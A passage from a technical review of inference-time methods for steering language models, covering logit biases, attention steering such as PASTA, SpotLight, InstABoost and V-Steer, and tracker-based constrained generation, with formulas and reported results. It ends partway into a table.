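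Pascual and colleagues tested it on a deliberately hard task. GPT-2-large, the model DECIDER also uses, had to write 90 tokens containing five unrelated keywords, such as "guide", "jump", "eight", "row" and "settle", with no other context. They compared a bias on the keywords alone with one that also covered similar words. Perplexity measures how poorly a language model, in this case a separate one, predicts a text, and lower values usually indicate more fluent text. Repetition is the share of four-token sequences that occur more than once.

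| Bias | Keywords that appeared | Perplexity | Repetition |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.6% | 34.6 | 2.4% |
| Keywords only, λ = 5 | 4.4% | 34.5 | 3.7% |
| Keywords only, λ = 10 | 52.0% | 46.7 | 7.2% |
| Keywords only, λ = 20 | 84.4% | 225.9 | 33.0% |
| With similar words, λ = 5 | 12.2% | 29.8 | 3.3% |
| With similar words, λ = 10 | 72.6% | 44.8 | 8.7% |
| With similar words, λ = 20 | 95.1% | 99.3 | 13.4% |

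Raising the probability of related words got more of the keywords into the text at every strength. This is the best evidence outside DECIDER for its central idea of encouraging related words. The text was also clearly more fluent at λ = 20, but at λ = 10 the difference in perplexity was within the variation between runs.

The keywords-only rows also show how unlikely a required word can be. Even with a bias of 5, fewer than one in twenty required words appeared. If a word has a probability of 0.00001, DECIDER's boost at α = 24 is 0.00024, which is too small to help. For words like this, the scaled boost can work only after related words have changed the context.

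Pascual and colleagues also tried adding up the similarities to all the remaining keywords instead of using only the largest, and repetition rose from 3.5% to 30.0%. This is evidence against the capped sum that DECIDER uses for "or".

Keyword2Text guarantees that all the keywords appear by increasing the strength λ exponentially as the text approaches its maximum length. When only enough room remains for the missing keywords, λ becomes infinite and the method writes them regardless of context. Starting λ at 20 instead of 5 raises the average perplexity from 58 to 236.

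Pascual and colleagues nevertheless conclude that forcing the words in does not harm fluency, and evidence from a different task supports this. They gave the model the first 30 words of a news article and keywords from the same article. Thirty evaluators per survey rated the results about as fluent and natural as GPT-2's uncontrolled text, and more consistent. Ten articles are a small sample, but the two results are compatible. Keywords from the same article fit what the model is writing, so the bias has to change its predictions less. How much control harms fluency depends on how far the required text is from what the model would have written anyway.

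### Why stronger control costs fluency

In *Improving Controllable Text Generation with Position-Aware Weighted Decoding*, Gu, Feng and colleagues (2022) studied where in the text the damage occurs when a separate classifier pushes a model towards an attribute such as a topic or a positive tone. One such system, PPLM, was given the opening "The potato" and the topic of the military. At low strength, it wrote about vegetables in European countries. At three times that strength, its text described the potato as "one of the world's first war weapons" and soon degenerated into "war war for war".

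The unmodified model's top candidates after "one of the world's first" included "vegetables", "crops" and "fruits", but PPLM put "war" at the top. Gu and colleagues conclude that the harm comes from applying the bias at positions where the attribute doesn't fit. Their remedy, called a regulator, adds up the model's probabilities for a list of words typical of the attribute, divides the total by a threshold, and multiplies the strength of the bias by the result. The bias therefore almost disappears when the total is low and grows when it exceeds the threshold. With the regulator, the model described the potato as one of the world's first major crops and mentioned the British navy in the next sentence.

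They tested the regulator on four existing systems by having them continue "My dog died" and "The food is awful" in a positive tone. With PPLM, each 10-percentage-point gain in positivity raised perplexity by about 14 points without the regulator and about 6 with it. In the other three systems, the increase also fell by more than half. A trained regulator helped too, but less than the simple word list. These results support the reasoning behind DECIDER's formula, since both methods steer less where the model gives the favored words a low probability.

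DECIDER scales each word's boost by that word's own probability, whereas the regulator uses the total for the whole group. In the classroom example, a shared boost of 24 × 0.11 = 2.64 would bring "learn" to 0.58 and "classroom" to 0.06. The required word would gain along with its neighbour, and the boost would still shrink wherever none of the favoured words suited the text. Splitting one word's probability between two tokens would not change the result. Neither paper tests this combination for required words, but in theory it keeps the advantage of DECIDER's scaling and avoids its oddest effect.

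### One learned bias for every step

All the methods so far rely on a person, a word list or a knowledge graph to decide which words to boost. Cohen, Samanta and colleagues (2026), in *Frustratingly Simple Black-Box Adaptation of Language Models via Logit Bias*, instead learned the boosts from results. They consider a company that can send requests to a model and add one number to each token's logit, but can't see or change the model's weights. The company uses the same list of numbers, called δ, at every step of every answer.

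The theory starts by applying the trade-off between satisfaction and KL divergence to whole answers instead of single words. Each answer gets a reward r, and the aim is to maximize the expected reward minus τ times the KL divergence from the original model. The solution multiplies each answer's original probability by exp(r/τ), so 1/τ takes the place of λ. Because the model writes one token at a time, the method has to translate this reweighting into a correction for each token.

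To estimate it, Cohen and colleagues had the model write many complete answers to training questions, scored each answer, and picked random positions in it. For each token y, they computed

Z(y) = average over all picked positions of [ exp(r/τ) / P(y) if the token there is y, and 0 otherwise ]

where P(y) is the probability the model gave to y at that position. The division compensates for the fact that rare tokens seldom turn up in the sample. A token with a probability of 0.01 appears about once in 100 opportunities, and each appearance then counts 100 times. The bias is the logarithm of Z(y) plus a small constant, shifted so that the average over the vocabulary is zero. The small constant keeps a token that never appeared from getting a bias of minus infinity.

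When the reward depends only on whether the final answer is correct, Z(y) is the chance of a correct answer after inserting y at a random position and letting the model continue. Doubling this chance raises the token's bias by about 0.7, ignoring the small constant.

The fixed bias raised the accuracy of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, from 30.3% to 33.1% on 5,000 questions from the mathematics benchmark MATH, a small but solid gain. On the graduate-level science test GPQA, accuracy rose from 22.2% to 28.9%, but the test set had only 45 questions, so the increase is three more correct answers and could easily be chance. In a second experiment, which rewarded short answers, the bias cut the average length by 8% for Llama and 5% for Google's Gemma, and did not change it for Alibaba's Qwen. Retraining a small set of added weights worked better than the fixed bias in both experiments.

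The bias learned for correct answers, a fixed list of values, made 137 of the tokens that appeared in the outputs more likely and 5,602 less likely. It raised the probability of the end-of-text marker and of words that introduce a solution, and it made the model less likely to start a new question or drift into the style of a lesson page. Some of the tokens it made more likely, such as "User", look like accidents of the data. Such accidents are likely because the method divides by small probabilities, so one chance appearance of a rare token can count thousands of times.

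A fixed list can't supply the right number for a particular calculation, because a token's value depends on what comes before it. A word like "Final" helps once the working is complete but does harm halfway through. The ideal correction therefore depends on the text so far and how it is likely to continue. A fixed bias matches that correction exactly only if the differences between tokens are the same in every context.

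Cohen and colleagues prove that the loss is limited if this is nearly true. But for answers of 1,024 tokens and a reward of 0 or 1, their bound guarantees an improvement only if the error, measured as the Euclidean distance between logit vectors over the vocabulary, stays below about 0.02 in every context. Real tasks are unlikely to meet that condition, so the evidence for the method has to come from the experiments.

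A rule checker can respond to the text so far, but its scores come from a hand-written condition and a graph that nobody has tuned to the outcome.

### Which models still allow it

Anyone who runs an open model can change its logits freely. Cohen and colleagues did this with the open-source program vLLM, and they point to similar controls in SGLang, llama.cpp and LM Studio. When a model runs on a company's servers, the company decides whether users can adjust the logits. As of May 2026, Cohen and colleagues also list the hosting service Fireworks AI among the providers that document a logit bias setting, and W&B's *Create Chat Completion* reference includes one for its hosted training service.

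Access has become narrower with OpenAI's models. In late 2026, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* reference still describes the logit_bias setting, next to an example that calls GPT-6.2 Astra, but it warns that models differ in the settings they support. This applies particularly to the newer reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. *OpenAI Chat Completions API Reference*, an unofficial guide last checked in March 2026, lists the company's o-series and its GPT-5 to GPT-5.2 reasoning models as rejecting the setting. According to *Temperature in GPT-5 models*, a developer on OpenAI's forum got it to work with the chat version of GPT-5, though only at certain sampling settings. OpenAI scheduled that model's shutdown for July 2026. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o are the OpenAI models most likely to accept a bias now. They are not reasoning models, and in October they were still on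 the company's list without a shutdown date.

Some methods need the model to return its token probabilities as well as accept a bias. A constant bias works without these probabilities, but DECIDER's formula and Cohen and colleagues' estimator both use them. According to an error message that users report in a forum thread titled *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, reasoning models don't return token probabilities, although one user still obtained some from GPT-5.1. A short list of the most probable tokens would be enough for DECIDER's formula, because the boost for the rest is close to zero.

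A bias sent to a hosted model also stays fixed for the length of a request. To change the biases as the text grows, a developer would have to request one token at a time, which is slow and can be expensive. In practice, developers have to run the model themselves to apply a rule that responds to every word.

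## Redirecting attention to earlier tokens

DECIDER also applies its rule to the words already in the text, so that attention heads give more weight to those that satisfy it.

Suppose the text is "The students enjoy learning in the" and the only required word still missing is "classroom". Under the sentence rule, with the strict "and", "learning" scores 1 because ConceptNet links it to "classroom". The text already contains the required words "students" and "enjoy", so they would score only if ConceptNet also linked them to "classroom".

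A target word counts as used once it is written, so a word already in the text can qualify only as a neighbour of a target that is still missing. The rule therefore increases attention to the parts of the text that prepare for the missing word, and its effect ends when the last target appears. Under the dialogue rule, however, a persona keyword such as "library" keeps drawing extra attention until the reply ends.

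### What the decision function does to a weight

The truth vector is the same for every head in every layer. For a head that gives weight aⱼ to token j, Xu and colleagues apply the same formula as for next-token probabilities:

new aⱼ = aⱼ·exp(α·Iⱼ·aⱼ) / Z

where Z again makes the weights add up to 1. With α = 12, the smallest of DECIDER's three settings, the formula multiplies a weight of 0.5 by exp(6), about 403, before dividing by Z. It multiplies a weight of 0.001 by only 1.012. A constant bias of B = 2, added to the attention score before softmax, multiplies any weight by about 7.4. If a single token satisfies the rule, its final weight is:

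| Weight before | Scaled boost, α = 12 | Constant bias, B = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.998 | 0.88 |
| 0.2 | 0.73 | 0.65 |
| 0.05 | 0.088 | 0.28 |
| 0.001 | 0.00101 | 0.0073 |

In a text of 1,000 tokens, the average weight is 0.001, so the scaled boost barely changes a typical token's weight and mostly reinforces what the head already attends to. Raising α doesn't solve this, because α would have to be 2,000 to multiply a weight of 0.001 by 7.4. A favoured token with a weight of 0.05 would then have its weight multiplied by exp(100), leaving almost no attention for other tokens. The sentences in DECIDER's first task average 13 words, where a typical weight is closer to 0.1 and the boost is a factor of about 3. Results from such short texts are weak evidence of how the method would perform on long ones.

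A large weight also doesn't always mean that a token's content matters. Language models tend to put disproportionate attention on the first few tokens of a text, and disturbing this pattern can destabilise generation. For that reason, *Inference-Time Attention Steering for Vision-Language-Action Driving Models* (Prasad, Ullrich and Graichen, 2026) leaves the first four positions out of its intervention. Xu and colleagues describe no such exception. If the opening word of a sentence satisfies the rule, the scaled boost could give it nearly all the weight in many heads.

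### From an attention weight to the next word

More attention to "learning" need not make "classroom" more likely. To see why, one has to follow the weight through the value vectors to the logits. Researchers do this with direct logit attribution, a way of splitting a logit into contributions from individual heads and tokens. Zeng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, write the direct contribution of token j, through one head, to the logit of a word y in a form equivalent to

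contribution = aⱼ·(vⱼ·u)

where vⱼ is the token's value vector and u is the direction that raises the logit of y through this head. The attention weight determines how much of the value the head passes on, while the dot product determines whether that value helps y or hurts it. If vⱼ·u is negative, more attention to token j lowers its direct contribution to y.

Increasing attention to a token can lower a word's logit even when the token's dot product vⱼ·u is positive, because softmax takes the added weight from other tokens. Suppose the word is "classroom" and vⱼ·u is 2 for "students", 0.5 for "learning" and 0 for everything else (invented numbers). With weights of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the head adds 0.6 + 0.1 = 0.7 to the logit of "classroom". If a bias raises the weight on "learning" to 0.5, the weight on "students" falls to about 0.19, and the head adds only 0.375 + 0.25 = 0.625. In general,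 a small increase in attention to a token raises a word's logit through that head only if the token's dot product is above the current weighted average of all the dot products.

The altered mixture also affects the output indirectly. It enters the feed-forward network and the later layers, where it changes the queries, keys and values, and therefore the attention weights. The word "classroom" becomes more likely only if its logit rises relative to the logits of competing tokens, and the same change may raise the logit of "library" more.

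Prasad and colleagues biased attention in a model that plans a car's path from camera images. They used an object detector to find a vehicle ahead, then added a bias of up to 4 to the attention scores of the image tokens that showed it. Across 50 simulated lane changes, a bias of 4 moved the planned path by about 17 centimetres on average, and the path tended to shift towards the other vehicle. The bias increased the vehicle's influence on the path without controlling whether the path moved towards or away from it. Biasing the first 8 layers moved the path by 2 centimetres, and biasing all 36 moved it by 68.

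### Letting the desired outcome choose the change

One way round this uncertainty is to compute which internal change would bring about the desired result. PPLM, the system that wrote about the military potato, does this with gradients, which measure how a small change in each internal number would affect an outcome. Dathathri, Madotto and colleagues (2019), in *Plug and Play Language Models*, call the cached keys and values H and add a correction ΔH to them, which starts at zero. They then update the correction several times:

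ΔH ← ΔH + η·g/‖g‖^γ

Here g is the gradient of log p(attribute | H + ΔH), where p is the probability that the text has the desired topic or tone, computed from a list of topic words or by a small classifier. The step size is η, and dividing by a power of the gradient's length keeps the steps manageable. The gradient accounts for both halves of the contribution formula, because changing the keys and values affects where the model attends and what it takes from there.

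This takes a lot of computation, because PPLM makes 3 to 10 updates before choosing each token, and each update needs a forward pass through the network and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The gradient also doesn't protect fluency, and Dathathri and colleagues warn that, left unchecked, the method quickly produces text that the model assigns low probability. They therefore add a penalty for KL divergence from the original predictions and combine the steered distribution p̃ with the original p in proportion to p̃^0.9·p^0.1, or with similar exponents. A word that the updates raised from 0.001 to 0.5 then gets only about half the weight of a word whose probability was 0.5 both before and after.

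DECIDER shifts attention without a backward pass, but it doesn't measure whether the shift helps. It relies on the assumption that attending to a neighbour of "classroom" brings the model closer to writing "classroom". The assumption is plausible, and DECIDER's coverage fell when Xu and colleagues switched the shift off.

### A rule built into the bias

Dong and colleagues had found support for a similar assumption before DECIDER. The method in Dong, Bhagavatula and colleagues (2021), in *On-the-Fly Attention Modulation for Neural Generation*, is usually called AttnM. It adds a number f to the attention scores before softmax:

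aⱼ = softmax(q·kⱼ/√d + fⱼ)

When the task is to write a sentence with required words, the prompt lists those words. Their tokens get f = 1 until the text contains them and f = 1/m afterwards, where m is the number of required words. With four required words, an unused word gets exp(0.75), or about 2.1, times the attention weight of a used one with the same original score. The rule of attending more to missing words is fixed here, whereas DECIDER lets the user write the rule.

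The idea came from measuring attention in a GPT-2-large that Dong and colleagues had trained further on the task. Peak attention to a required word averaged 0.434 when the word made it into the sentence and 0.376 when it didn't. This difference alone is weak evidence that attention makes the model include a word, since attention may peak simply because the model is copying the word at that moment. The intervention, AttnM, provides better evidence. With greedy decoding, it raised coverage from 76.5% to 79.2%, and human judges also rated the sentences as more fluent. The gain was larger for models with less training. After training on 10 examples, coverage rose from 27.1% to 36.6%. With beam search over 20 partial sentences, AttnM raised coverage from 79.6% to 81.9%. Xu and colleagues list the beam search result and its accompanying scores for AttnM in their own comparison, although they describe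 all the methods there as guiding the same base model without training.

For story writing, Dong and colleagues used a different bias, the inverse of the attention each earlier sentence had just received. This evens out attention across the story. The share of consecutive sentences that repeated each other exactly fell from 35% to 17%.

### Emphasising a marked passage

In most later work, the user chooses the tokens by marking a passage of the prompt, usually an instruction. Three systems differ mainly in the size of the bias and in which attention heads receive it.

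*Tell Your Model Where to Attend* (Zhang, Singh and colleagues, 2023) introduces PASTA, which steers attention only in selected heads. In those heads, it multiplies the weight of every unmarked token by 0.01 and rescales the weights to add up to 1. This is the same as multiplying the marked tokens' weights by 100 before rescaling, or adding 4.6 to their scores before the softmax. To choose the heads, Zhang and colleagues steered each one separately on 1,000 examples from each of several tasks and kept those that ranked high on all of them. LLaMA-7B, one of their test models, has 1,024 heads, so using four tasks would take about four million runs, though the selection is needed only once per model. PASTA worked best when it steered 50 to 100 heads and did worse when it steered all of them.

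SpotLight avoids the search by steering all heads, but only when the marked passage gets too little attention. Venkateswaran and Contractor (2025), in *Spotlight Your Instructions*, first compute the passage's current share ψ of a head's attention. If ψ is below a target s, they add

B = log(s/ψ)

to the scores of all its tokens. Suppose the target is 0.1 and the current share is 0.02. The bias multiplies the passage's weight by 5, but rescaling then reduces the share from 0.1 to 0.1/1.08, about 0.093. The target is therefore something the method approaches and never quite reaches. With target s, the new share always lies between s/(1 + s) and s. The formula for λ from the previous section, with ψ in place of p, would hit the target exactly.

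InstABoost is the simplest of the three. Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025), in *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, add the same constant B to the scores of all instruction tokens, in every head and layer. The table compares these methods with AttnM and DECIDER:

| Method | Factor on a favoured token's weight | Heads | Choice of tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
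| DECIDER | exp(α·I·a) | No selection described | User-written rule |
| AttnM | exp(1) if unused, exp(1/m) if used | All heads in chosen layers | Built-in rule |
| PASTA | 100 | Chosen by testing | Marked passage |
| SpotLight | s/ψ, if the share is too small | All | Marked passage |
| InstABoost | exp(B) | All | Marked passage |

(The factors apply before rescaling.) The method for choosing tokens is independent of the method for boosting them. For example, a rule checker could choose the tokens and a constant bias could boost them, which would avoid the weakness of DECIDER's formula in long texts. None of these papers tests that combination.

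These methods make models follow instructions more often. Venkateswaran and Contractor tested them on 541 requests with conditions that a program can check, such as a minimum length or a word that must appear three times. On average across seven open models, the share of requests with every condition met rose from 43% to 51% with SpotLight and to 44% with PASTA. In five-turn conversations, SpotLight also halved the decline in accuracy from the first turn to the last.

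PASTA's own tests show that steering can make a model follow an instruction more reliably but use the rest of the prompt less well. In one test, a model had to read a short biography and return the person's occupation in JSON, a standard data format, with the instruction marked for emphasis. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, produced valid JSON 29% of the time without steering and 92% with it, but the share of answers that also contained the right occupation fell from 25% to 19%. LLaMA-7B improved on both measures when the search for heads had included this task. When it hadn't, valid JSON rose from 60% to 88%, but correct occupations fell from 55% to 49%.

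### When emphasis crowds out the question

Guardieiro and colleagues' theory of this trade-off builds on Logicbreaks, a simplified mathematical model in which a transformer layer applies if-then rules to a set of known facts. The transformer draws these rules from its prompt, unlike the condition that DECIDER's checker evaluates. Some rules come from the instruction and others from the rest of the context, and attention determines how strongly each one affects the next step.

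Suppose m instruction rules and k context rules apply at a given step. After a bias of B on the instruction, and ignoring some very small terms, each instruction rule gets a share of

exp(B) / (m·exp(B) + k)

and each context rule gets 1/(m·exp(B) + k). With two instruction rules and eight context rules, the instruction starts with 20% of the attention. A bias of 2 raises that to 65%, and each context rule drops from 10% to 4.4%. For the context to override the instruction, its influence would have to be about 2.3 times as strong as before.

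The theory also predicts when this goes wrong. Much of the context doesn't compete with the instruction but supplies details the answer needs, such as the question itself. If B is so large that these details fall below the level at which they take effect, the model follows the instruction but fails at the task. In a small model that Guardieiro and colleagues ran on logic problems, accuracy fell only slightly, from 99.6% to 99.3%, as B rose to 2.5. The theory assumes that attention goes almost entirely to the rules that apply and that these have a simple if-then form. Real attention heads don't fit these assumptions exactly, so the theory is a guide to the direction of the effects but not their size.

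Their main experiment compared the methods on 15 tasks with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model from Meta. Three groups of tasks asked the model to take on a persona, to answer with a given emotion, or to answer factual questions:

| Success rate | Persona | Emotion | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt only | 86.0% | 69.3% | 62.5% |
| PASTA | 88.5% | 82.3% | 56.0% |
| SpotLight | 79.0% | 92.7% | 58.0% |
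| InstABoost | 92.5% | 88.0% | 62.5% |

The margins of error are between 3 and 7 percentage points, so InstABoost's lead on personas and SpotLight's on emotions are both uncertain. Attention steering clearly helped with emotions but didn't help with factual questions, where the model presumably lacks the knowledge to answer. The comparison also somewhat favours InstABoost over PASTA, because Guardieiro and colleagues tuned the strengths of InstABoost and SpotLight on separate examples but kept PASTA's fixed.

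SpotLight typically fails by making the model ignore the question. In one example, the instruction called for sadness and the question was "How do you define art?" With a target share of 0.2, the model gave a sad answer about art. With 0.4, it only described how sad it felt. InstABoost still produced an answer about art when it multiplied the instruction's weight by 19, near the top of the tested range.

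The formulas suggest that this is because SpotLight's minimum share most affects the heads that originally gave the instruction the least attention. If a head gives the instruction 2% of its attention, InstABoost and SpotLight at these settings both raise the share to just under 30%. If another head gives it only 0.1%, perhaps because that head tracks the question, InstABoost raises the share to 1.9%, while SpotLight still raises it to 29%.

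By this measure, DECIDER's scaled boost is very conservative, since it leaves such heads almost unchanged. It is riskier in heads that already attend strongly to a favoured token. If a head gives half its attention to that token, the boost cuts the total attention on all other tokens from 0.5 to 0.002. If the head was also carrying information about the rest of the sentence, most of that information is lost.

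### Attention between a label and its rule

All these methods favour certain tokens regardless of which position is attending to them, but in logic problems the useful link is often between two particular positions. *Improving Chain-of-Thought for Logical Reasoning via Attention-Aware Intervention* (Nguyen, Dang and Inoue, 2026) uses problems with numbered rules, such as "Rule14: If something is round then it is red". The model's reasoning then refers to "Rule14", and this reference may be far from the rule's text.

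They therefore strengthened attention from each label to the text of its own rule, and could block attention from the label to the text of other rules with a hard mask. They strengthened attention by adding c·median(S) + b to the score, where S stands for a head's attention scores and c and b are settings. The median adjusts the change to each head, since the typical size of the scores varies between heads. But when b is zero, as in the main experiments, the formula as printed weakens attention to the label's own rule in any head whose median score is negative.

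Nguyen and colleagues applied this only in heads where tokens attend mostly to themselves or copy earlier phrases, about 7% to 20% of the total. With it, Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, solved 17 more of 600 problems from the ProofWriter benchmark, raising its accuracy from 79.7% to 82.5%. Accuracy for Microsoft's Phi-4 stayed at 76.3%. Steering all heads sometimes brought larger gains but was riskier, and replacing the median with a large constant could lower accuracy. Many of the remaining errors came from choosing the wrong rule or from the final comparison with the question, and a better link between label and text doesn't fix those errors.

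The intervention ran only while the model read the prompt. To do the same while the model writes, a DECIDER-style checker would have to score pairs of positions. Its truth vector currently has one value per word.

### Editing the values instead

Zeng and colleagues' V-Steer, published in July 2026, scales the cached value vectors and leaves the attention weights unchanged. A head's output is the sum of weights times values, so multiplying vⱼ by 2.5 has the same effect on token j's contribution as multiplying aⱼ by 2.5 without rescaling the weights. The other tokens' contributions stay the same. In the example with "students" and "learning", scaling the value of "learning" by 2.5 raises the head's contribution to "classroom" from 0.7 to 0.85, whereas the equivalent change in attention lowered it to 0.625. If a token's value vector points away from the desired word, scaling it up would push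 the output further from that word.

V-Steer is meant to settle conflicts between two instructions in a prompt, such as a system instruction to answer in English and a user's request for French. It runs the model over the prompt once and computes how much each instruction contributes, through each attention head, to the logit of the most likely first token. In heads where the lower-priority instruction contributes more, V-Steer multiplies the higher-priority instruction's values by 3.5 and the lower-priority instruction's values by 0.25.

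In one setting of a test with such conflicts, V-Steer raised the rate at which Llama-3.1-8B followed the system instruction from 6.8% to 83.5%. Across all models and settings, the rate rose from below 18% to between 70% and 92%. Adding "You must always follow this constraint" to the system instruction achieved at most 32%. Changing attention weights directly achieved 58% to 79%, less than V-Steer in every setting. On a broader benchmark, V-Steer also followed rules better than models trained for the purpose, with 70.8% against 64.9% for Llama-3.1-8B. On the benchmark's ordinary text tasks, it scored 40.3%, below the best trained model's 59.4%.

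The choice of heads affected stability more than the success rate. Steering all heads raised the success rate slightly, from 83.5% to 83.9% in the setting above, but it also raised the share of outputs that collapsed into repetition from 0.02% to 0.29%. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that selected heads work better, and it doesn't contradict SpotLight and InstABoost, whose biases can be much weaker than PASTA's.

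A cruder version of V-Steer treats the whole system message as the higher-priority instruction and the whole user message as the lower-priority one. It reduced accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 66.1% to 57.6%. The cause is the same as with over-focus, because the suppressed user message contains the question. Weaker suppression cut the loss to 1.9 points and still raised compliance with the system instruction from 6.8% to 60.6%.

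### Speed and access

V-Steer makes its changes once, after the model has read the prompt, and reuses them for every token the model writes. Zeng and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B took 10.3 milliseconds per token without steering and 10.4 with V-Steer. Changing attention directly raised this to 24.7 milliseconds, 2.4 times the unsteered time.

Editing the attention weights slows a model down mainly because it rules out fast attention programs such as FlashAttention at every step. These programs combine the scores, softmax and weighted sum in one operation and never store the full table of weights, because moving it in and out of memory would take longer than the calculation. *Spectral Attention Steering for Prompt Highlighting* (2026) describes a method that keeps this speed by intervening before the model computes the attention scores.

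An additive bias doesn't always require the slower attention code. Prasad and colleagues consider it compatible with FlashAttention, but their experiment shows that this depends on the installed software. They supplied the bias through the attention mask, the table that normally hides later tokens. The part of the driving model that plans the path accepted the mask. The part that explains the planned manoeuvre used a fast program without a mask, so the bias never reached it. Its text stayed the same in every run, which the researchers could easily have mistaken for robustness if they had not logged each call.

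DECIDER's formula computes the boost from the original attention weights, so it cannot work with a program that never stores them. A constant bias on the tokens that satisfy the rule would not need the weights, and a program could update the bias at every step if the attention software accepts a mask.

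## Getting required words into the text: separate attention and search

Redirecting attention to earlier tokens does little to introduce a word that the text doesn't contain yet. DECIDER has two other ways to do this. It lets the model attend to the target words before writing them, and its beam search reserves some places for partial sentences that have just added a target word.

### Attention to words outside the text

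Xu and colleagues store the target words' keys and values before generation starts. At each step, every attention head applies a separate softmax to the scores for these words, which gives a distribution over the target words alone. The decision function then shifts this distribution towards the target words that satisfy the rule.

Suppose the text so far is "The students enjoy", and a head splits its attention to the targets with 0.5 on "students", 0.2 on "enjoy" and 0.3 on "classroom" (invented numbers). Only "classroom" is missing from the text. If ConceptNet doesn't link "students" or "enjoy" to "classroom", then "classroom" scores 1 and the other two score 0. With α = 12, the formula multiplies the weight on "classroom" by exp(3.6), about 37, and its share rises from 0.3 to 0.94.

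The scaled boost works much better on this short list than on a long text, because the average weight across four targets is 0.25, which gives a factor of about 20. It still has little effect in a head that doesn't attend to the missing word.

In the dialogue task, the rule seems to contribute nothing at this step. If the stored words are the persona keywords, as the task description implies, they all satisfy the rule, and the formula only exaggerates differences in the attention the head already gives them. Xu and colleagues report worse replies without this step, so sharper attention may help by itself, but that would not be evidence that the logic helps.

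Xu and colleagues say they feed in the target words "individually", which could mean one at a time or as a single sequence separate from the text. In a single sequence, the vectors for "classroom" depend on which targets come before it. A word fed in alone occupies the first position, so its key could attract the extra attention that models give to opening tokens, whatever the word means.

### Two distributions that add up to 2

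The head now has one distribution over the target words and another over the text so far. DECIDER concatenates them, meaning that it puts one list of weights after the other, and multiplies the combined list by the matching values. Each distribution adds up to 1, so as printed the combined weights add up to 2. Writing o_C for the weighted average of the targets' values and o_T for that of the text, the head passes on

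o = o_C + o_T

The model was trained only with attention weights that add up to 1. If the two averages have the same length and point the same way, the output is twice as long as either. If they have the same length but are at right angles, it is about 1.4 times as long. Later layers rescale their inputs, but this doesn't undo the change, because the model adds the attention output to the token's own vector before rescaling. A longer output therefore makes up a larger share of the sum.

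The usual way to combine two sets of keys is a single softmax over both. It gives

o = g·o_C + (1 − g)·o_T, with g = S_C / (S_C + S_T)

where S_C is the sum of exp(score) over the target words and S_T is the same sum over the text. The share g differs from head to head and from step to step. If S_C is 0.5 and S_T is 9.5, perhaps in a head that mainly tracks grammar, the target words get 5% of the attention.

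DECIDER's settings include a parameter ρ, which is 0.6 for sentences and 0.4 for conversation. The 2024 version of the paper doesn't define ρ or use it in any formula. The best guess is that ρ is a fixed weight on one distribution, with 1 − ρ on the other, because that would bring the total back to 1. It's unclear which distribution would get ρ.

Either way, a fixed weight would be a strong intervention. In the sentence task, the target words would receive either 60% or 40% of the attention in every head at every step, even in the head that would otherwise have given them 5%. They would keep that share even after the text contained them all. The rule would then no longer favour any target, but each head would still mix in the targets' values, which may encourage repetition.

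### Why not put the words in the prompt?

A prompt that lists the required words also gives the model keys and values for them before they appear in the sentence. These share one softmax with the rest of the text, so each head computes how much weight to give them. The model computes the vectors for "classroom" in the context of the request, so they can encode that the word is required. If the word goes through the model separately, its vectors encode only what the model associates with the word itself. GPT-2-large wasn't trained to follow requests, so leaving out the request makes little difference. It would probably matter more for a current chat model.

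Processing the required words separately lets a program control their influence directly. Hazarika, Namazifar and Hakkani-Tür (2022), in *Attention Biasing and Context Augmentation for Zero-Shot Control of Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, showed how much this control can matter. They trained BART to hold conversations and then tried to make it ask more questions without further training. BART has an encoder that reads the input and a decoder that writes the output. Cross-attention lets the decoder use the encoder's representation of the input.

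To do so, they ran 1,000 example questions through the encoder, averaged the results, and put this average in front of the encoded conversation. A single softmax covered both the average and the conversation. Adding the average alone barely changed the share of replies with a question, from 29.1% to 29.3%. When they also multiplied the attention on the average by 5 for the first six tokens of the reply, and rescaled the weights to add up to 1, the share rose to 35.2%. Ratings of fluency and relevance did not change significantly. An attempt to make replies more positive also showed no gain until they added this attention bias.

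A model may ignore material in an unfamiliar form. DECIDER's separate softmax prevents this by giving the target words attention whether or not the head would otherwise have attended to them. Raising their share from 5% to 60% has the same effect as multiplying their weights by about 28 in a joint softmax, well above the factor of 5 that Hazarika and colleagues chose. In another experiment, they biased attention towards a fact the reply was meant to use. A factor of 50 raised perplexity from 9.7 to 12.2, because the model then practically ignored the conversation.

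They also mention that biasing the decoder's self-attention, which is its attention to its own output, ruined the text in early trials. GPT-2 has no cross-attention, so DECIDER has to use self-attention. Other methods have biased it successfully in models like GPT-2, where it covers the prompt as well as the output. BART's decoder sees only its own reply through self-attention and presumably depends on it for grammar.

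### Training a model to track what is missing

If retraining is an option, the model can learn to use a record of which required words are still missing. Mention Flags, which Yufei Wang and colleagues presented in 2021, gives each input token a flag at every step: 0 if it isn't part of a required word, 1 if the word is still missing and 2 once the output contains it. The model learns a vector for each flag and adds these vectors to the keys and values in cross-attention. Finished sentences in the training data have no missing words left, so the model learns to associate a remaining 1 with more text to come.

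Wang, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Rule-Execution Tracking Machine For Transformer-Based Text Generation*, extended the idea from required words to logical rules. A rule might demand "apple" in the first sentence, 15 words in that sentence, and "orange" or "oranges" in the fourth. The model reads the rule as part of its input. Each basic condition also has a logic tracker, a small Python program that inspects the text so far and reports one of three states: not yet relevant, in progress, or satisfied. For a length condition, the tracker can add a number, such as the words still to be written. (A fourth state marks the connectives, which need no tracking.)

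A small network turns the report for input token i at step j into two vectors, m and n. Cross-attention then uses

score = q·(kᵢ + mᵢⱼ)/√d

in place of the ordinary score, and passes on vᵢ + nᵢⱼ in place of vᵢ. DECIDER's checker can only raise or lower a weight. The trackers also change what a head passes on, so a message such as "three words left" can reach the next layer. The model has to learn what the message means, however, and the checker needs no such training.

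The model unexpectedly learned from conditions joined by "or" that it could stop with conditions unmet. A training text that contains "oranges" may not contain "orange", in which case the tracker for "orange" was still unsatisfied at the end of the text. Wang and colleagues solved this by marking all the alternatives as satisfied once one of them was.

They tested the trackers with T5, an encoder-decoder model from Google, on five-sentence stories. The figures give the share of stories that met the whole condition:

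| Condition | T5 | T5 with trackers |
|---|---|---|
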